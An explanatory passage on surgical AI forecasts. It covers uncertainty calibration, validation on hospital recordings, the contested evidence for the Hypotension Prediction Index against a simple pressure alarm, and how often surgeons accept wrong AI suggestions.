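Suppose five networks each give a standard deviation of 5 minutes, so the average of their variances is 25. For a familiar operation, they might predict 38, 39, 40, 41 and 42 minutes. The variance between these predictions is 2, so the total variance is 27 and the standard deviation is 5.2 minutes. At an unfamiliar hospital, they might predict 20, 30, 40, 50 and 60 minutes. The average forecast is still 40 minutes, but the variance between predictions is 200, so the total variance is 225 and the standard deviation is 15 minutes. A system that showed only the networks' own standard deviation would display 5 minutes in both cases, which is the error in the worked example.

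### Where the stated range comes from

| Method | How it works | What it assumes | When it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted spread | The network outputs a standard deviation as well as a time | Errors follow the chosen curve, and new cases resemble the training cases | In unfamiliar operations, where the spread may be as wrong as the time |
| Repeated runs with dropout | The software runs one network several times with random parts switched off, and measures how much the results differ | The differences reflect how little the training data settled | When every run makes the same mistake |
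| Ensemble | Several networks make the forecast, and the software measures how much they differ | The networks make different mistakes | When shared data or shared parts lead them all to the same mistake |
| Conformal prediction | The software adds a margin based on errors in past cases that developers set aside | The new case comes from the same mix as those past cases | After a change of hospital, equipment or technique, and in groups that are harder than average |
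| Temperature scaling | One constant adjusts all the confidence scores | The model is overconfident to the same degree everywhere | When overconfidence differs between phases or patients |

Ng and colleagues trained networks to predict a spread for each case. They started with 107,755 records from a large US health system and kept 86,796 after removing implausible durations and other unsuitable records. For the bell-curve version, the penalty for each case during training was

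log(spread) + error² ÷ (2 × spread²)

If the network states a spread of 5 minutes, the penalty for an error of 15 minutes is 6.1 points, compared with 3.2 for a stated spread of 15 minutes. For an error of 2 minutes, the penalty is 1.7 points with the narrow spread and 2.7 with the wide one. The network therefore minimises its total penalty by predicting a narrow spread only when its errors are usually small.

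The best model that estimated a spread for each case had an average error of 23.2 minutes, almost the same as the 23.1 minutes for the best model with a fixed spread. But its probabilities fitted the actual durations much better. On a typical case, it gave the actual duration about 1.8 times the probability density that the fixed-spread model did. It also produced the best bookings when idle theatre time and overruns had different costs. Ng and colleagues used only information available before surgery, so their results do not show how well a video model can estimate its spread during an operation.

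Rivoir, Bodenstedt and colleagues (2020), in *Rethinking Anticipation Tasks*, applied dropout to instrument forecasts. They trained and tested a network on the Cholec80 recordings to forecast the use of five instruments that surgeons need only occasionally. They ran the network ten times for each frame, each time with a random 20% of its units switched off, and treated the variation between runs as uncertainty. At a three-minute horizon, the model was as accurate as a version without dropout. Discarding its most uncertain forecasts reduced the error.

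Uncertainty tracked error best for the scissors, the clip applier and the specimen bag, which are used in particular phases. It was less reliable for the irrigator and the bipolar forceps, whose use varies more. The researchers also checked whether uncertainty about the scissors fell when the clip applier appeared, since surgeons clip the duct before they cut it. It fell clearly when the model only had to predict whether the scissors would be used within three minutes, but hardly at all when it had to predict the exact time.

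Rivoir and colleagues tested whether uncertainty rises with error, which is a weaker requirement than coverage. A model that always stated a third of the true spread would rank operations perfectly by uncertainty, but its 90% range would contain the true value in only 42% of them.

Wu, Zou and colleagues (2023), in *Nonlinear regression of remaining surgery duration from videos*, combined the two ideas in BD-Net, an ensemble of Bayesian networks, which work with a range of plausible internal settings instead of a single one. The training pushes the members to make different errors. BD-Net estimates both the remaining surgery duration and its uncertainty in a single run, and it predicted the duration more accurately than earlier methods on 101 cataract operations and 80 gallbladder removals. That result doesn't test whether the stated uncertainty is reliable. The members also share one image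 network, so they all miss anything it fails to detect.

Conformal prediction does not assume that errors follow a particular distribution. Suppose a hospital sets aside 19 past operations and records the size of the forecast's error at the same point in each. For a 90% range, it uses the 18th smallest error, because 18 is 90% of 20, the 19 past operations plus the new one. If that error is 25 minutes, a forecast of 40 minutes becomes "15 to 65 minutes". Provided the new operation comes from the same mix as the other 19, the range will contain the true time in at least 90% of cases on average.

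The guarantee does not ensure that the range is narrow enough to use. In *Conformal forecasting for surgical instrument trajectory*, Sangalli, Sarwin and colleagues (2025) predicted how an instrument would move over the next eight video frames in pituitary surgery. With a target of 70%, their range for the direction covered 69.8% of movements, but it spanned 112 degrees. The direction and distance ranges were both right for only 44% of movements. Correcting for making two predictions at once raised this to 68%, but widened the direction range to 212 degrees, more than half a circle.

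If a display shows a 90% range for the finishing time and another for the time of the next instrument, both ranges may be right in as few as 80% of cases. Widening each range to 95% coverage would raise that minimum to 90%.

Temperature scaling is the simplest correction. It divides a network's raw scores by a constant before turning them into probabilities, and a constant above 1 makes the network less confident. *Enhancing Surgical Documentation through Multimodal Visual-Temporal Transformers and Generative AI* (2025) used a constant of 1.86 for detecting objects in surgical video. The equivalent for the model in the worked example would be multiplying every stated spread by three. This would work if the model were equally overconfident in all operations, but it would make the range too wide in operations where the original spread was right.

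### Good averages can hide bad cases

Greater accuracy does not guarantee better calibration. *Spatiotemporal Recognition of Abdominal Wall Layers During Optical Trocar Entry* (Athreya, Melehy and colleagues, 2026) describes software that recognises layers of tissue as the surgeon pushes a camera port through the abdominal wall. The full system was more accurate than a version that judged each frame separately (65% against 60%), and its output was much steadier. But one of its components, used without the later stages, gave better probabilities than the full system on a score that heavily penalises confident mistakes, so a steady display is weak evidence that the stated confidence is right.

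For part of the data, a model's wrong answers can have lower uncertainty than its right ones. *MEGAN* (2025) describes a model that grades bowel inflammation in endoscopy videos. Its wrong grades mostly had higher uncertainty than its right ones, but the reverse was true for one of the four grades, which experts also find ambiguous.

*When accuracy hides risk* (Xiang, Yu and Xu, 2026) shows how an error limit that holds on average can fail for the hardest cases. In a gallbladder removal, the surgeon should see clearly that only two structures enter the gallbladder before clipping either. The paper's software confirms this view or asks the surgeon to check again. It judges the current view and doesn't forecast. It was set to confirm at most 10% of inadequate views on average. In a test on 300 videos from 18 countries, it wrongly confirmed 8 of the 39 disputed views (21%), which only one of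 three experts had accepted.

A more accurate model may wrongly confirm more disputed views. In the training videos, 27% of the inadequate views were disputed. If the model halves its false confirmations of clearly inadequate views from 6% to 3%, and the developers keep the overall rate at 10%, the rate for disputed views rises from 21% to 29%. A stricter threshold that also met the limit for disputed views reduced wrong confirmations from 8 to 2, but it also reduced the share of adequate views confirmed in time from 35% to 10%.

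The same arithmetic applies to a timing forecast's 90% range. If one operation in six is difficult, the range could contain the actual time in 98% of routine operations but only half of difficult ones, and still be right 90% of the time overall. Staff may be unable to tell at the start which operations will be difficult, but a hospital can identify them afterwards from its recordings and check them separately.

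Published studies seldom contain enough information to check a forecast's stated certainty. *Current validation practice undermines surgical AI development* (Reinke, Li and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 46 papers on surgical AI from a leading 2023 conference. Only one reported confidence intervals, and only one reported prediction intervals (ranges for individual outcomes). A simpler review of 89 papers from the 2025 conference found no general improvement.

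### A test on the hospital's own recordings

A hospital can replay recordings of its own operations through the system, feeding in each frame only when it would have arrived in theatre. It should use consecutive operations, including difficult ones, and leave out any that the supplier used for training or setting the ranges. It should also fix the pass marks before seeing the results. Xiang and colleagues did this by locking their code, thresholds and analysis plan before they downloaded the test labels.

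The number of operations matters far more than the number of frames, since each operation has only one finishing time. When Reinke and colleagues accounted for how similar frames from the same operation are, the margins of error for one task became up to 13 times wider.

To measure coverage by phase, the hospital notes the stated range at the start of each phase of every operation, and later checks whether the actual finishing time fell inside it. For each phase, if the 90% range is correct, about six of 60 finishing times should fall outside it. Eleven or more would do so by chance only about 3% of the time. The model in the worked example would miss about 35. The hospital should also record the width of each range, because a range of "0 to 180 minutes" would cover nearly every finishing time but be too wide to be useful.

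Misses need to be counted separately for difficult groups, such as operations with heavy bleeding. By the formula that Xiang and colleagues use, 22 operations without a miss are enough to show, with 90% confidence, that the miss rate is no more than 10%. Showing that it is no more than 5% takes 45 operations, and no more than 1% takes 230. Any miss raises the number required. A hospital with eight recordings of such operations cannot establish that the forecast is safe for that group, and should either collect more recordings or exclude the group from the intended use.

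To check the worst errors, the hospital finds the largest early error and the largest late error in each operation during the period when someone would act on the forecast. Someone should watch the recordings of the worst cases to find the cause. Dividing each error by the stated standard deviation shows whether the stated uncertainty gave any warning of it. If errors follow a bell curve, an error of more than three standard deviations should occur in about 3 operations in 1,000. In the worked example, errors of more than 15 minutes, which is three times the stated standard deviation, occur in almost a third of operations.

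The last measurement is how quickly the system corrects its forecast after an unexpected event. A clinician who cannot see the forecast marks each such event in the recordings, such as bleeding, an added step or a change to open surgery. The hospital then measures how long the system takes to widen its range, and how long it takes to reach a range that contains the true finishing time and continues to contain it. In one unusually long pituitary operation, the version of PitRSDNet that used its record of earlier steps corrected its forecast much sooner than the version without it. A correction is too late if it arrives after staff have acted on the forecast, for example by phoning for the next patient 25 minutes before the expected end.

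A hospital can test how the forecast responds to losing the camera view in the same way, by blanking or blurring two minutes of a recording. If the countdown continues with the same narrow range, its stated certainty does not depend on what the camera shows.

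## Blood-pressure warnings: the forecast with the most clinical evidence

Tests on recordings can show whether a forecast is accurate, but not whether patients do better when staff act on it. The theatre forecast with the most evidence on that point is the Hypotension Prediction Index (HPI), which Edwards Lifesciences sells as software for its patient monitors. More than ten randomised trials have tested it. Most found that patients spent less time with low blood pressure, but the largest found no reduction in complications. Anaesthetists also disagree about whether the index is any better than the pressure reading on the same screen. Anyone choosing a theatre forecast should likewise ask whether it beats a simple rule and whether patients do better when staff act on it.

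### From pressure trace to alert

The monitor records blood pressure continuously, through a thin tube in an artery or a cuff around a finger. The software measures 23 features of the pressure wave and combines them into a score from 0 to 100 using logistic regression, a standard method that weights each feature, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability. Hatib, Jian and colleagues, who developed the software, chose the 23 features from about 3,000 single features and 2.6 million combinations. The final list is a trade secret, but the current mean arterial pressure (MAP) was among the candidates.

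When the score reaches 85, the monitor sounds an alert. If the score stays there for 40 seconds, a window also pops up and suggests treatment. In the brochure *Acumen Hypotension Prediction Index software*, Edwards Lifesciences promises users that they can predict hypotension sooner and act ahead of time.

In 2018 the developers reported an area under the curve of 0.95 for predicting hypotension five minutes ahead. This is the probability that a randomly chosen moment before hypotension gets a higher score than a randomly chosen moment not followed by hypotension. Random guessing would give 0.5 and perfect prediction would give 1.

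### How the choice of data flattered the index

Enevoldsen and Vistisen (2022), in *Performance of the Hypotension Prediction Index May Be Overestimated*, argued that these results were implausibly good. At one alarm setting, the index appeared to catch more than 60% of hypotensive episodes with almost no false alarms. They said a likely explanation was how the developers had picked their examples.

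The developers took their examples of coming hypotension from readings 5, 10 or 15 minutes before the MAP fell below 65 mmHg, whatever the value of those readings. They took their examples of no hypotension from the midpoints of half-hour stretches in which every reading was above 75 mmHg. A reading of 70 could therefore enter the data only if hypotension followed it, which left out every patient whose pressure dipped to 70 and then recovered.

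An invented example shows how much this matters. Suppose an anaesthetist records the MAP at 1,000 moments and tests the rule "warn whenever it is below 75". Hypotension follows 60 of the 200 moments when the MAP is below 75, and 20 of the 800 when it is 75 or higher.

| | All 1,000 moments | Without the 140 recoveries |
|---|---|---|
| Below 75, hypotension follows | 60 | 60 |
| Below 75, no hypotension | 140 | 0 |
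| 75 or higher, hypotension follows | 20 | 20 |
| 75 or higher, no hypotension | 780 | 780 |
| Warnings that come true | 30% | 100% |
| Hypotensive episodes with a warning | 75% | 75% |
| Other moments correctly left without a warning | 85% | 100% |

Seven in ten warnings are false when all the data are included, but leaving out the recoveries makes every warning come true, even though the patients and the rule are the same. When Enevoldsen and Vistisen simulated this effect, the area under the curve for the current MAP rose from 0.75 to 0.93.

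The same selection may have damaged the index itself as well as its test results. If a MAP below 75 is always followed by hypotension in the training data, no other feature of the wave can improve the prediction below that level, and some would make it worse. Training would then lead the software to rely almost entirely on the current MAP. Enevoldsen and Vistisen called this speculation because they could not inspect the formula. But it can be tested without the formula, because such an index would rise almost exactly as the MAP fell, and vice versa.

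Later studies did little to resolve the question. Of the eight that Enevoldsen and Vistisen found, three had selected their data in the same way, and three more had suspiciously similar results but did not clearly describe how the researchers chose the moments without hypotension. A study by Ranucci and colleagues avoided the bias and reported an area under the curve of 0.77, but it included only 77 hypotensive episodes.

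Most of these studies also started from the outcome and looked back at the score, which makes their positive predictive values meaningless. The positive predictive value is the share of alerts that hypotension follows, and it depends on how many hypotensive and normal examples the researchers chose to include. It was 93% in the original paper, at a much lower alarm setting, and 13% in the study by Ranucci and colleagues. Neither figure is the chance that an alert in theatre is correct. Measuring that chance requires monitoring whole operations, counting every alert and recording whether hypotension follows.

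### The index against a simple pressure alarm

The developers had compared the index with the recent change in MAP, which is a weak baseline because a fall from 100 to 90 is far less worrying than an equal fall from 80 to 70. The natural baseline is the current MAP, which every anaesthetist already watches. *Ability of an Arterial Waveform Analysis-Derived Hypotension Prediction Index* (Davies, Vistisen and colleagues, 2020) was the only one of the eight later studies to make that comparison. It reported an area under the curve of 0.93 for the index and 0.81 for the MAP. Vistisen and Enevoldsen later questioned that result because the index's curve showed signs of the selection bias and the MAP's did not.

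In *Hypotension Prediction Index Is Equally Effective in Predicting Intraoperative Hypotension*, Mulder, Harmannij-Markusse and colleagues (2024) ran the index alongside normal monitoring in 100 patients. An alarm at a mean arterial pressure (MAP) of 73 mmHg agreed with the index's alarm 97% of the time. For predicting hypotension within five minutes, the area under the curve was 0.89 for the index, 0.88 for the current MAP and 0.66 for the change in MAP. Hypotension followed 32% of the index's alarms and 33% of MAP alarms set at 72 mmHg. Mulder and colleagues concluded that a MAP alarm at 72 or 73 mmHg could replace the index.

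Opinion of the earlier evidence was also changing. In *The hypotension prediction index is not a validated predictor of hypotension* (2024), Vistisen and Enevoldsen report that an erratum had retracted the main conclusion of a published validation study. They argue that Edwards should revalidate or rebuild the index, and that it must then outperform a free alarm set between 70 and 75 mmHg.

The most practical comparison comes from Amsterdam. In *The hypotension prediction index versus mean arterial pressure in predicting intraoperative hypotension*, Rellum, Noteboom and colleagues (2025) analysed 91 operations with 448 hypotensive episodes. The anaesthetists could not see the index. An alert counted as true only if it stayed on until hypotension began. The last column of the table is calculated from the share of true alerts.

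| Alert | Average lead time (min) | True alerts | Missed episodes | False alerts per true one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Index at 85 for 40 seconds (pop-up) | 2.6 | 56% | 1.1% | 0.8 |
| Index at 85, immediate | 2.4 | 31% | 1.1% | 2.3 |
| MAP below 70, immediate | 1.8 | 32% | 1.4% | 2.1 |
| MAP below 72, immediate | 2.2 | 27% | 0.8% | 2.7 |
| MAP below 75, immediate | 3.5 | 20% | 3.0% | 3.9 |
| MAP below 72 for 40 seconds | Same as pop-up | 50% | 0.5% | 1.0 |

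The lead time is short, given that the developers trained the product on readings from up to 15 minutes ahead. Two and a half minutes is long enough to inject a drug, but probably not to run in a bag of fluid. A higher MAP threshold gives a longer warning but more false alerts.

The pop-up gives fewer false alerts than the pressure alarms on today's monitors, mostly because its 40-second wait filters out brief dips. An immediate alarm at 72 mmHg gives nearly three false alerts for each true one, and the pop-up gives fewer than one. With the same wait, half of the alerts from a simple alarm at 72 mmHg were true, and it gave as much warning as the pop-up. Each false alert may lead to a drug that the patient does not need, and staff may stop paying attention to an alarm that is usually wrong.

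The remaining gap, between 50% and 56%, is too small to rely on. The published margins of error are a fraction of a percentage point, which is implausibly narrow for 91 patients. If the pop-up caught nearly all 448 episodes and 56% of its alerts were true, it gave about 800 alerts, and the margin of error from chance alone would be at least three percentage points either way.

### The case for the index

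Rellum and colleagues still see good reasons to prefer the index for now. Hospitals would have to reconfigure their monitors to add a 40-second wait to a pressure alarm. The index has been through many trials, but nobody had yet tested an alarm with this delay in one. Staff can also use the index's score to judge roughly how urgent the situation is, whereas a pressure alarm is either on or off.

They also doubt that the index merely mirrors the MAP. The same score occurred at a range of pressures, which suggests that other features of the wave affect it. Two measures can also correlate closely without being interchangeable. A score that rises a minute before the pressure falls would correlate with it almost as well as one that rises at the same time, but would be much more useful. This is fair in principle, but in their own data the index gave no more warning than an alarm at 72 mmHg.

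Researchers also disagree about how to test the score. Enevoldsen and Vistisen proposed checking it at fixed times before each outcome, such as five or ten minutes. Rellum and colleagues consider this unreasonable because the signs of hypotension build up gradually, so a score that is normal ten minutes before an episode may still rise in time to be useful. They instead started from each alert and tracked what followed, which is closer to what staff experience.

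Two earlier studies had also worked forward from the alert, and both reported good results. In one, hypotension followed 80% of alerts at a score of 85, and 96% of predictions of normal pressure were right. Enevoldsen and Vistisen object that the researchers did not explain how they matched predictions to outcomes, and did not test the current MAP in the same way. Davies, Sessler and Jian (2024) then compared the two kinds of test directly in *Comparison of differences in cohort (forwards) and case control (backwards) methodological approaches*. Jian is one of the index's developers.

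The developers also defended leaving out cases in which the MAP ended up between 65 and 75 mmHg. They argued that if an alert sounds and the MAP then settles at 70, the false alarm does little harm, and a response might even help the patient. Their argument depends on whether treating a pressure of 70 helps patients, which only a trial can show.

On present evidence, the index predicts hypotension about as well as the current MAP does. It could still be useful if it led staff to treat patients better. Edwards's monitor also shows measures such as how much the heart's output varies with each breath, which help an anaesthetist choose between fluid and a drug. But those measures are separate from the forecast, and staff could use them after any alarm.

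### Less hypotension in most trials

Most of the randomised trials compare two groups. In one, a high score prompts staff to give fluid, a vasopressor (a drug that raises pressure by narrowing blood vessels) or a drug that strengthens the heartbeat. In the other, staff manage blood pressure without the index.

The usual measure of success is the time-weighted average below 65 mmHg. Researchers multiply how far the MAP is below 65 by the number of minutes it stays there, then divide by the length of the operation. Lai, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *Hypotension prediction index for prevention of intraoperative hypotension*, found averages of 0.02 mmHg with the index and 0.37 mmHg without it. Over 490 minutes, the typical length of operation in their study, 0.37 mmHg is equivalent to about 18 minutes at a MAP of 55, and 0.02 mmHg to about one minute.

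The table lists this trial with six others. HYPE, by Wijnberge and colleagues, and *Hypotension Prediction Index for Prevention of Hypotension*, by Maheshwari, Shimada and colleagues, both appeared in 2020. Tsoumpa and colleagues published their trial in 2021. *Year in Review 2025* describes a trial in lung surgery by Habicher and colleagues. *The Effect of Using Hypotension Prediction Index to Reduce Intraoperative Hypotension* reports a trial in planned caesareans under spinal anaesthesia. The largest trial is *Hemodynamic Management Guided by the Hypotension Prediction Index in Abdominal Surgery*, by Ripollés-Melchor, Tomé-Roca and colleagues (2025).

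| Trial | Patients | Score that prompted treatment | Comparison group | Time-weighted average below 65 mmHg, with index v without | Other results, with index v without |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HYPE | 60 | 85 | Usual care, aiming for a MAP of at least 65 | Lower | No difference in hypotension after surgery |
| Maheshwari and colleagues | 214 | 85 | Usual care | No difference | Less hypotension in episodes where staff acted |
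| Tsoumpa and colleagues | 99 | 85 | Protocol based on blood flow and pressure | 0.16 v 0.50 mmHg | More time with high pressure |
| Lai and colleagues | 60 | 85 | Treatment once MAP was below 65 | 0.02 v 0.37 mmHg | Median MAP 88 v 78 mmHg |
| Habicher and colleagues | 150 | 70 | Usual care | Fewer and shorter episodes | Kidney injury 6.7% v 4.2% |
| Caesarean trial | 96 | Index guidance | Monitoring without the index | 0.24 v 1.67 mmHg | Less nausea and vomiting |
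| Ripollés-Melchor and colleagues | 917 | 80 | Each hospital's usual care | Not measured | Vasoactive drugs in 89% v 77% |

The trial by Lai and colleagues compared early with late treatment, so the reduction in hypotension, although it looks convincing, does not show that the forecast caused it. Staff in the comparison group waited until the MAP was below 65, by which time hypotension had begun. Staff in the other group acted at a score of 85, which corresponds to a MAP of about 72. Starting treatment at 72 will lead to fewer readings below 65 than waiting for 65, with or without machine learning.

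A fair test would give both groups an early alarm. *Comparison of a mean arterial pressure alarm to the hypotension prediction index* (Mulder, Florax and colleagues, February 2026) sets out the plan for such a trial. It randomly assigns 142 patients to one of two groups. In one group the alarm sounds when the index exceeds 85, and in the other it sounds when mean arterial pressure drops below 72 mmHg. The researchers cover part of the monitor so that staff do not know which alarm they are hearing. They aim to show that the pressure alarm prevents hypotension about as well as the index alarm.

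Following a set treatment protocol could also explain part of the benefit. A small trial in Giessen, Germany, *Artificial intelligence-based predictive hemodynamic monitoring in conjunction with goal-directed therapy*, separated this effect from that of the index by comparing three groups: usual care, a treatment protocol alone, and the same protocol with the index. But no group had a simple early alarm, so the trial cannot show whether any added benefit from the index came from prediction or from earlier treatment.

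Staff also have to act on an alert for it to have any effect. Maheshwari and colleagues found no overall reduction in hypotension, but there was less hypotension in the episodes where clinicians intervened. The index may work if staff follow it, as its defenders conclude, but the researchers made this comparison after seeing the main result, and the clinicians chose when to intervene. They may have held back in the hardest cases, such as during heavy bleeding, where patients would have done worse anyway.

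Staff in nearly all these trials knew which patients had the index, and anaesthetists may watch blood pressure more closely when they know researchers are counting low readings. Funding is another concern, since *Application of AI Models for Preventing Surgical Complications* lists Edwards Lifesciences as the funder of HYPE and three other studies of the index. One of those three, by Bao, Kumar and colleagues, followed 425 patients at 11 US centres but compared them with past patients, so other changes in care could explain any difference. The trial by Tsoumpa and colleagues had no outside funding and still found less hypotension.

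### No clear gain in complications, kidney injury or deaths

Anaesthetists try to prevent low blood pressure (hypotension) because patients who have it under anaesthetic are more likely to suffer kidney injury, heart damage and death. This association does not establish whether preventing hypotension also prevents those outcomes.

The trial by Ripollés-Melchor and colleagues compared care with and without the index in patients having major abdominal surgery at 27 hospitals in Spain and one in Jordan. All the hospitals had experience with the index. Moderate or severe kidney injury occurred in 6.1% of patients with the index and 7.0% without it, and complications of any kind in 31.9% and 29.7%. Five patients with the index and four without it died within 30 days. None of these differences was statistically significant.

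The trial was too small to rule out a modest benefit. The researchers had planned it to detect a fall in kidney injury from 10% to 5%, but the rate without the index was only 7%. After adjustment, the results are compatible with a change in risk between a 46% reduction and a 49% increase. By the usual formula, a trial would need about 19,000 patients to reliably detect a fall from 7% to 6%.

The trial also recorded neither blood pressure nor how closely staff followed the protocol, so it cannot show whether the index failed to reduce hypotension or whether less hypotension failed to protect the kidneys. But staff did treat the two groups differently. They gave vasoactive drugs to 89% of patients with the index and 77% of those without it, and the typical dose of ephedrine, the most common of these drugs, was 30 mg with the index and 18 mg without it. Three patients with the index had a cardiac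 arrest, three had heart muscle injury and two had a stroke, compared with none in the other group. The numbers are small enough that these differences could be due to chance, but future trials should count the same events.

Ripollés-Melchor, Zorrilla-Vaca and colleagues (2025) pooled eight trials with 1,534 patients in *Impact of hypotension prediction index-guided management on intraoperative hypotension and postoperative outcomes* and found much the same. Patients managed with the index spent about 20 fewer minutes with a MAP below 65 mmHg. Their odds of kidney injury were 15% lower and their odds of complications 10% higher, but both differences could easily be chance. Only four trials reported these outcomes, and the 917-patient trial supplied 70% of their patients, so the pooled result is not strong independent confirmation. Without that trial, the odds of kidney injury were 22% higher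 with the index, again with a wide margin of error.

Several of these researchers had received fees from Edwards, but their result was not favourable. They rated the evidence on hypotension as at high risk of bias, mainly because staff knew which patients were monitored with the index. Another meta-analysis, *Effectiveness of the hypotension prediction index in non-cardiac surgeries*, pooled 11 trials and also found less hypotension but no difference in kidney injury.

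It is less clear whether the index leads staff to overtreat patients. The 11-trial analysis found no increase in high blood pressure, and staff gave about 230 ml less fluid per patient. But Tsoumpa and colleagues found that patients monitored with the index spent more time with high pressure. So did *Hypotension Prediction Index Software Compared with Standard Advanced Haemodynamic Monitoring*, a non-randomised study of past aortic operations, in which patients with the index spent more time with a MAP above 90 and above 100 and had no less hypotension. It cites research on 678 older patients with long-standing high blood pressure, in whom kidney injury was most common when the MAP fell below 80 or rose above 96, so raising the pressure too far could also harm such patients.

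In the caesarean trial, women monitored with the index had less nausea and vomiting. They were awake under spinal anaesthesia, which often lowers blood pressure abruptly. The result is plausible and matters to patients, but it does not show that the index protects organs or works better than a simple alarm.

Large trials of blood-pressure targets suggest that keeping the pressure up may not help most patients. Kant, van Klei and colleagues (2025), in *Proactive vs Reactive Treatment of Hypotension During Surgery*, assigned patients at two Dutch hospitals to usual care or to MAP targets of 70, 80 or 90 mmHg, with higher targets for patients at greater risk of hypotension. They did not test minute-by-minute warnings, but they did test the same idea of acting before the pressure falls. They stopped the trial after 3,247 of a planned 5,000 patients because a benefit had become too unlikely. Six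 months later, the two groups' disability scores were 17.7 and 18.2 on a scale of 100, and none of 23 other outcomes differed significantly.

A second large trial, IMPROVE-multi, also found no benefit from personalised pressure targets in major abdominal surgery. Legrand and colleagues conclude in a commentary that raising the MAP mainly with drugs does not improve the outcomes that matter to patients, as the American College of Cardiology reports in *Complications After Noncardiac Surgery Not Improved With Personalized Perioperative BP Management* (2025).

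By contrast, an earlier French trial, INPRESS, found less organ damage when staff tailored the target to each patient's normal pressure. But the comparison group's pressure could fall very low before staff treated it, and the two groups received their drugs in different ways. One explanation that fits all three trials is that very low pressure does harm, while small improvements above that level make little difference. If so, a warning that mostly prevents brief, shallow dips would reduce the minutes below 65 without changing the patient's outcome.

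### Why an alert is hard to check once staff act on it

A blood-pressure warning is meant to prompt treatment that prevents the predicted hypotension. If the anaesthetist treats the patient and the pressure stays normal, nobody can tell whether the treatment worked or the alert was false.

Suppose hypotension would follow 50 of every 100 alerts if nobody acted. Staff treat 80% of the true alerts and 80% of the false ones, and every treatment works. They prevent 40 of the 50 episodes, so hypotension follows only ten alerts and the forecast appears to be right 10% of the time. At another hospital, a worse forecast would be right for 30 alerts in 100, but staff treat only 20% of the true alerts and 20% of the false ones. They prevent six episodes and see the other 24, so the worse forecast appears to be right 24% of the time, more than twice as often as the better one.

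Staff can also be misled in the opposite direction. In the first hospital, the pressure stays normal in all 80 treated patients, although only 40 needed treatment. An anaesthetist prone to automation bias could count all 80 as successes and trust the next alert more.

Hiding the forecast solves only part of this problem. The anaesthetists in the Amsterdam study could not see the index, but they could see the blood pressure and treated it as usual. Rellum and colleagues had no record of these treatments. They therefore took a sudden rise from a MAP below 70 mmHg, such as 5 mmHg within 20 seconds, as a sign that someone had given a drug, and excluded the alert before it. They acknowledge that any treatment they missed would make a true alert look false.

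Leaving out treated patients also biases the result, because staff do not choose whom to treat at random. Suppose again that 50 of 100 alerts are true, and that skilled anaesthetists treat 40 of the 50 patients who would otherwise develop hypotension and ten who would not. Only ten of the 50 untreated patients then develop hypotension, so the forecast appears to be right 20% of the time instead of 50%.

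The problem gets worse if the developers use these records to update the model. When staff prevented a patient's hypotension, the case would enter the training data as an example of normal pressure. The model could then learn not to warn in the situations where its warnings had worked.

A hospital can reduce this problem by recording the time and dose of every treatment, and by measuring accuracy before staff see the alerts. After that, it is safest to compare patients rather than alerts. If the hospital randomly assigns which operations have the alerts switched on, the difference in outcomes shows the alerts' effect, even though nobody can tell which individual alerts were true.

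### What carries over to timing forecasts

Every theatre forecast should be compared with a simple rule, since simple rules for phases and finishing times have already beaten complex models in some tests. The rule should work under the same conditions as the forecast. In Amsterdam, much of the index's apparent advantage over the pressure alarm disappeared once the alarm had the same 40-second wait. A prompt to call the next patient could gain a similar advantage from a filter unrelated to prediction.

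Selection bias can affect timing forecasts in the same way. Suppose a supplier tests whether its model can recognise that fewer than 25 minutes remain, but compares those moments only with moments when more than an hour remains. Almost any model would do well, because the test leaves out the period between 25 and 60 minutes, when a coordinator most needs help. A buyer should ask which moments the supplier excluded and why.

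The second test also applies, but the outcome to measure depends on who uses the forecast. For a coordinator, a trial shows the benefit if it finds less idle time without longer waits for patients. An anaesthetist who uses the same forecast to time a muscle relaxant needs evidence about patients, such as how many move during surgery or still have muscle weakness afterwards. In the trials of the index, fewer minutes of low blood pressure did not lead to fewer complications, and a better-timed dose might likewise make no difference to recovery.

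Timing forecasts are easier to check than blood-pressure warnings after staff have acted on them. An operation still ends if the nurse has already called the next patient, so the hospital can compare the forecast with the actual finishing time. The forecast can still influence the result, though. A surgeon who sees "ten minutes left" might hurry. If a nurse opens a stapler because the system predicted it would be needed, the surgeon may use it simply because it is ready. Acting on an instrument forecast could therefore make it look more accurate, whereas acting on a blood-pressure warning tends to make it look less accurate.

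The index's accuracy figures do not carry over to surgical video, because they describe a pressure wave that the monitor measures continuously and an event with a fixed definition, and neither applies to video. Each operation also provides more evidence for checking blood-pressure warnings than for checking predicted finishing times. The 91 operations in Amsterdam contained 448 hypotensive episodes, whereas a hospital would need 448 operations to check as many finishing times.

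## Do staff notice when the AI is wrong?

Having a surgeon or anaesthetist make the final decision makes a system safe only if staff reject wrong outputs much more often than right ones, and the evidence that they do is mixed. In one experiment, surgeons accepted 61% of wrong suggestions about where to cut. In another, intensive-care doctors stopped 83% of unsafe drug doses, but they had plenty of time and had already chosen a dose themselves. No published experiment appears to have given theatre staff wrong timing forecasts.

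### Surgeons and wrong overlays

Morais, Godbole and colleagues tested 19 surgeons on 20 still frames from robotic gallbladder removals, with overlays suggesting where to make an incision. The overlays were mock-ups rather than the output of a real AI system, and some were wrong. The surgeons accepted 43 of 71 wrong suggestions (60.6%) and 76.9% of correct ones, and 65.4% of all their decisions were right. These figures come from the paper in *Surgical Endoscopy*, as reported by the surgical newsletter STITCHES in *The surgeon in the loop* (2026).

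These percentages imply that about 160 suggestions were correct, of which the surgeons accepted 123. Someone who accepted all 231 suggestions without looking would have been right 69% of the time, slightly more often than the surgeons. But that comparison treats accepting a wrong suggestion and rejecting a correct one as equally bad. Accepting a wrong suggestion is worse because a cut in the wrong place can injure the bile duct, whereas a surgeon who rejects a correct suggestion can still cut in the right place.

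The gap between the two acceptance rates is a better measure of how well the surgeons could tell when the AI was right or wrong. It was 16 percentage points, on a scale where zero means they could never tell and 100 means they always could. Because there were so few decisions, the true gap could be anywhere from about 3 to 29 points, and the range is probably wider because each surgeon made several of the decisions.

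Still frames may have made the errors harder to spot, because a surgeon in theatre can move the camera or pull on the tissue to identify a structure. But the surgeons in the experiment also had no bleeding or ongoing operation to distract them. Almost a third of the suggestions were wrong, which should have made them cautious, and a product that is rarely wrong may get less scrutiny. The 61% is therefore a poor estimate of what would happen with a real system in live surgery, but it is still good evidence against assuming that a qualified surgeon will catch the error.

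### Intensive-care doctors and unsafe doses

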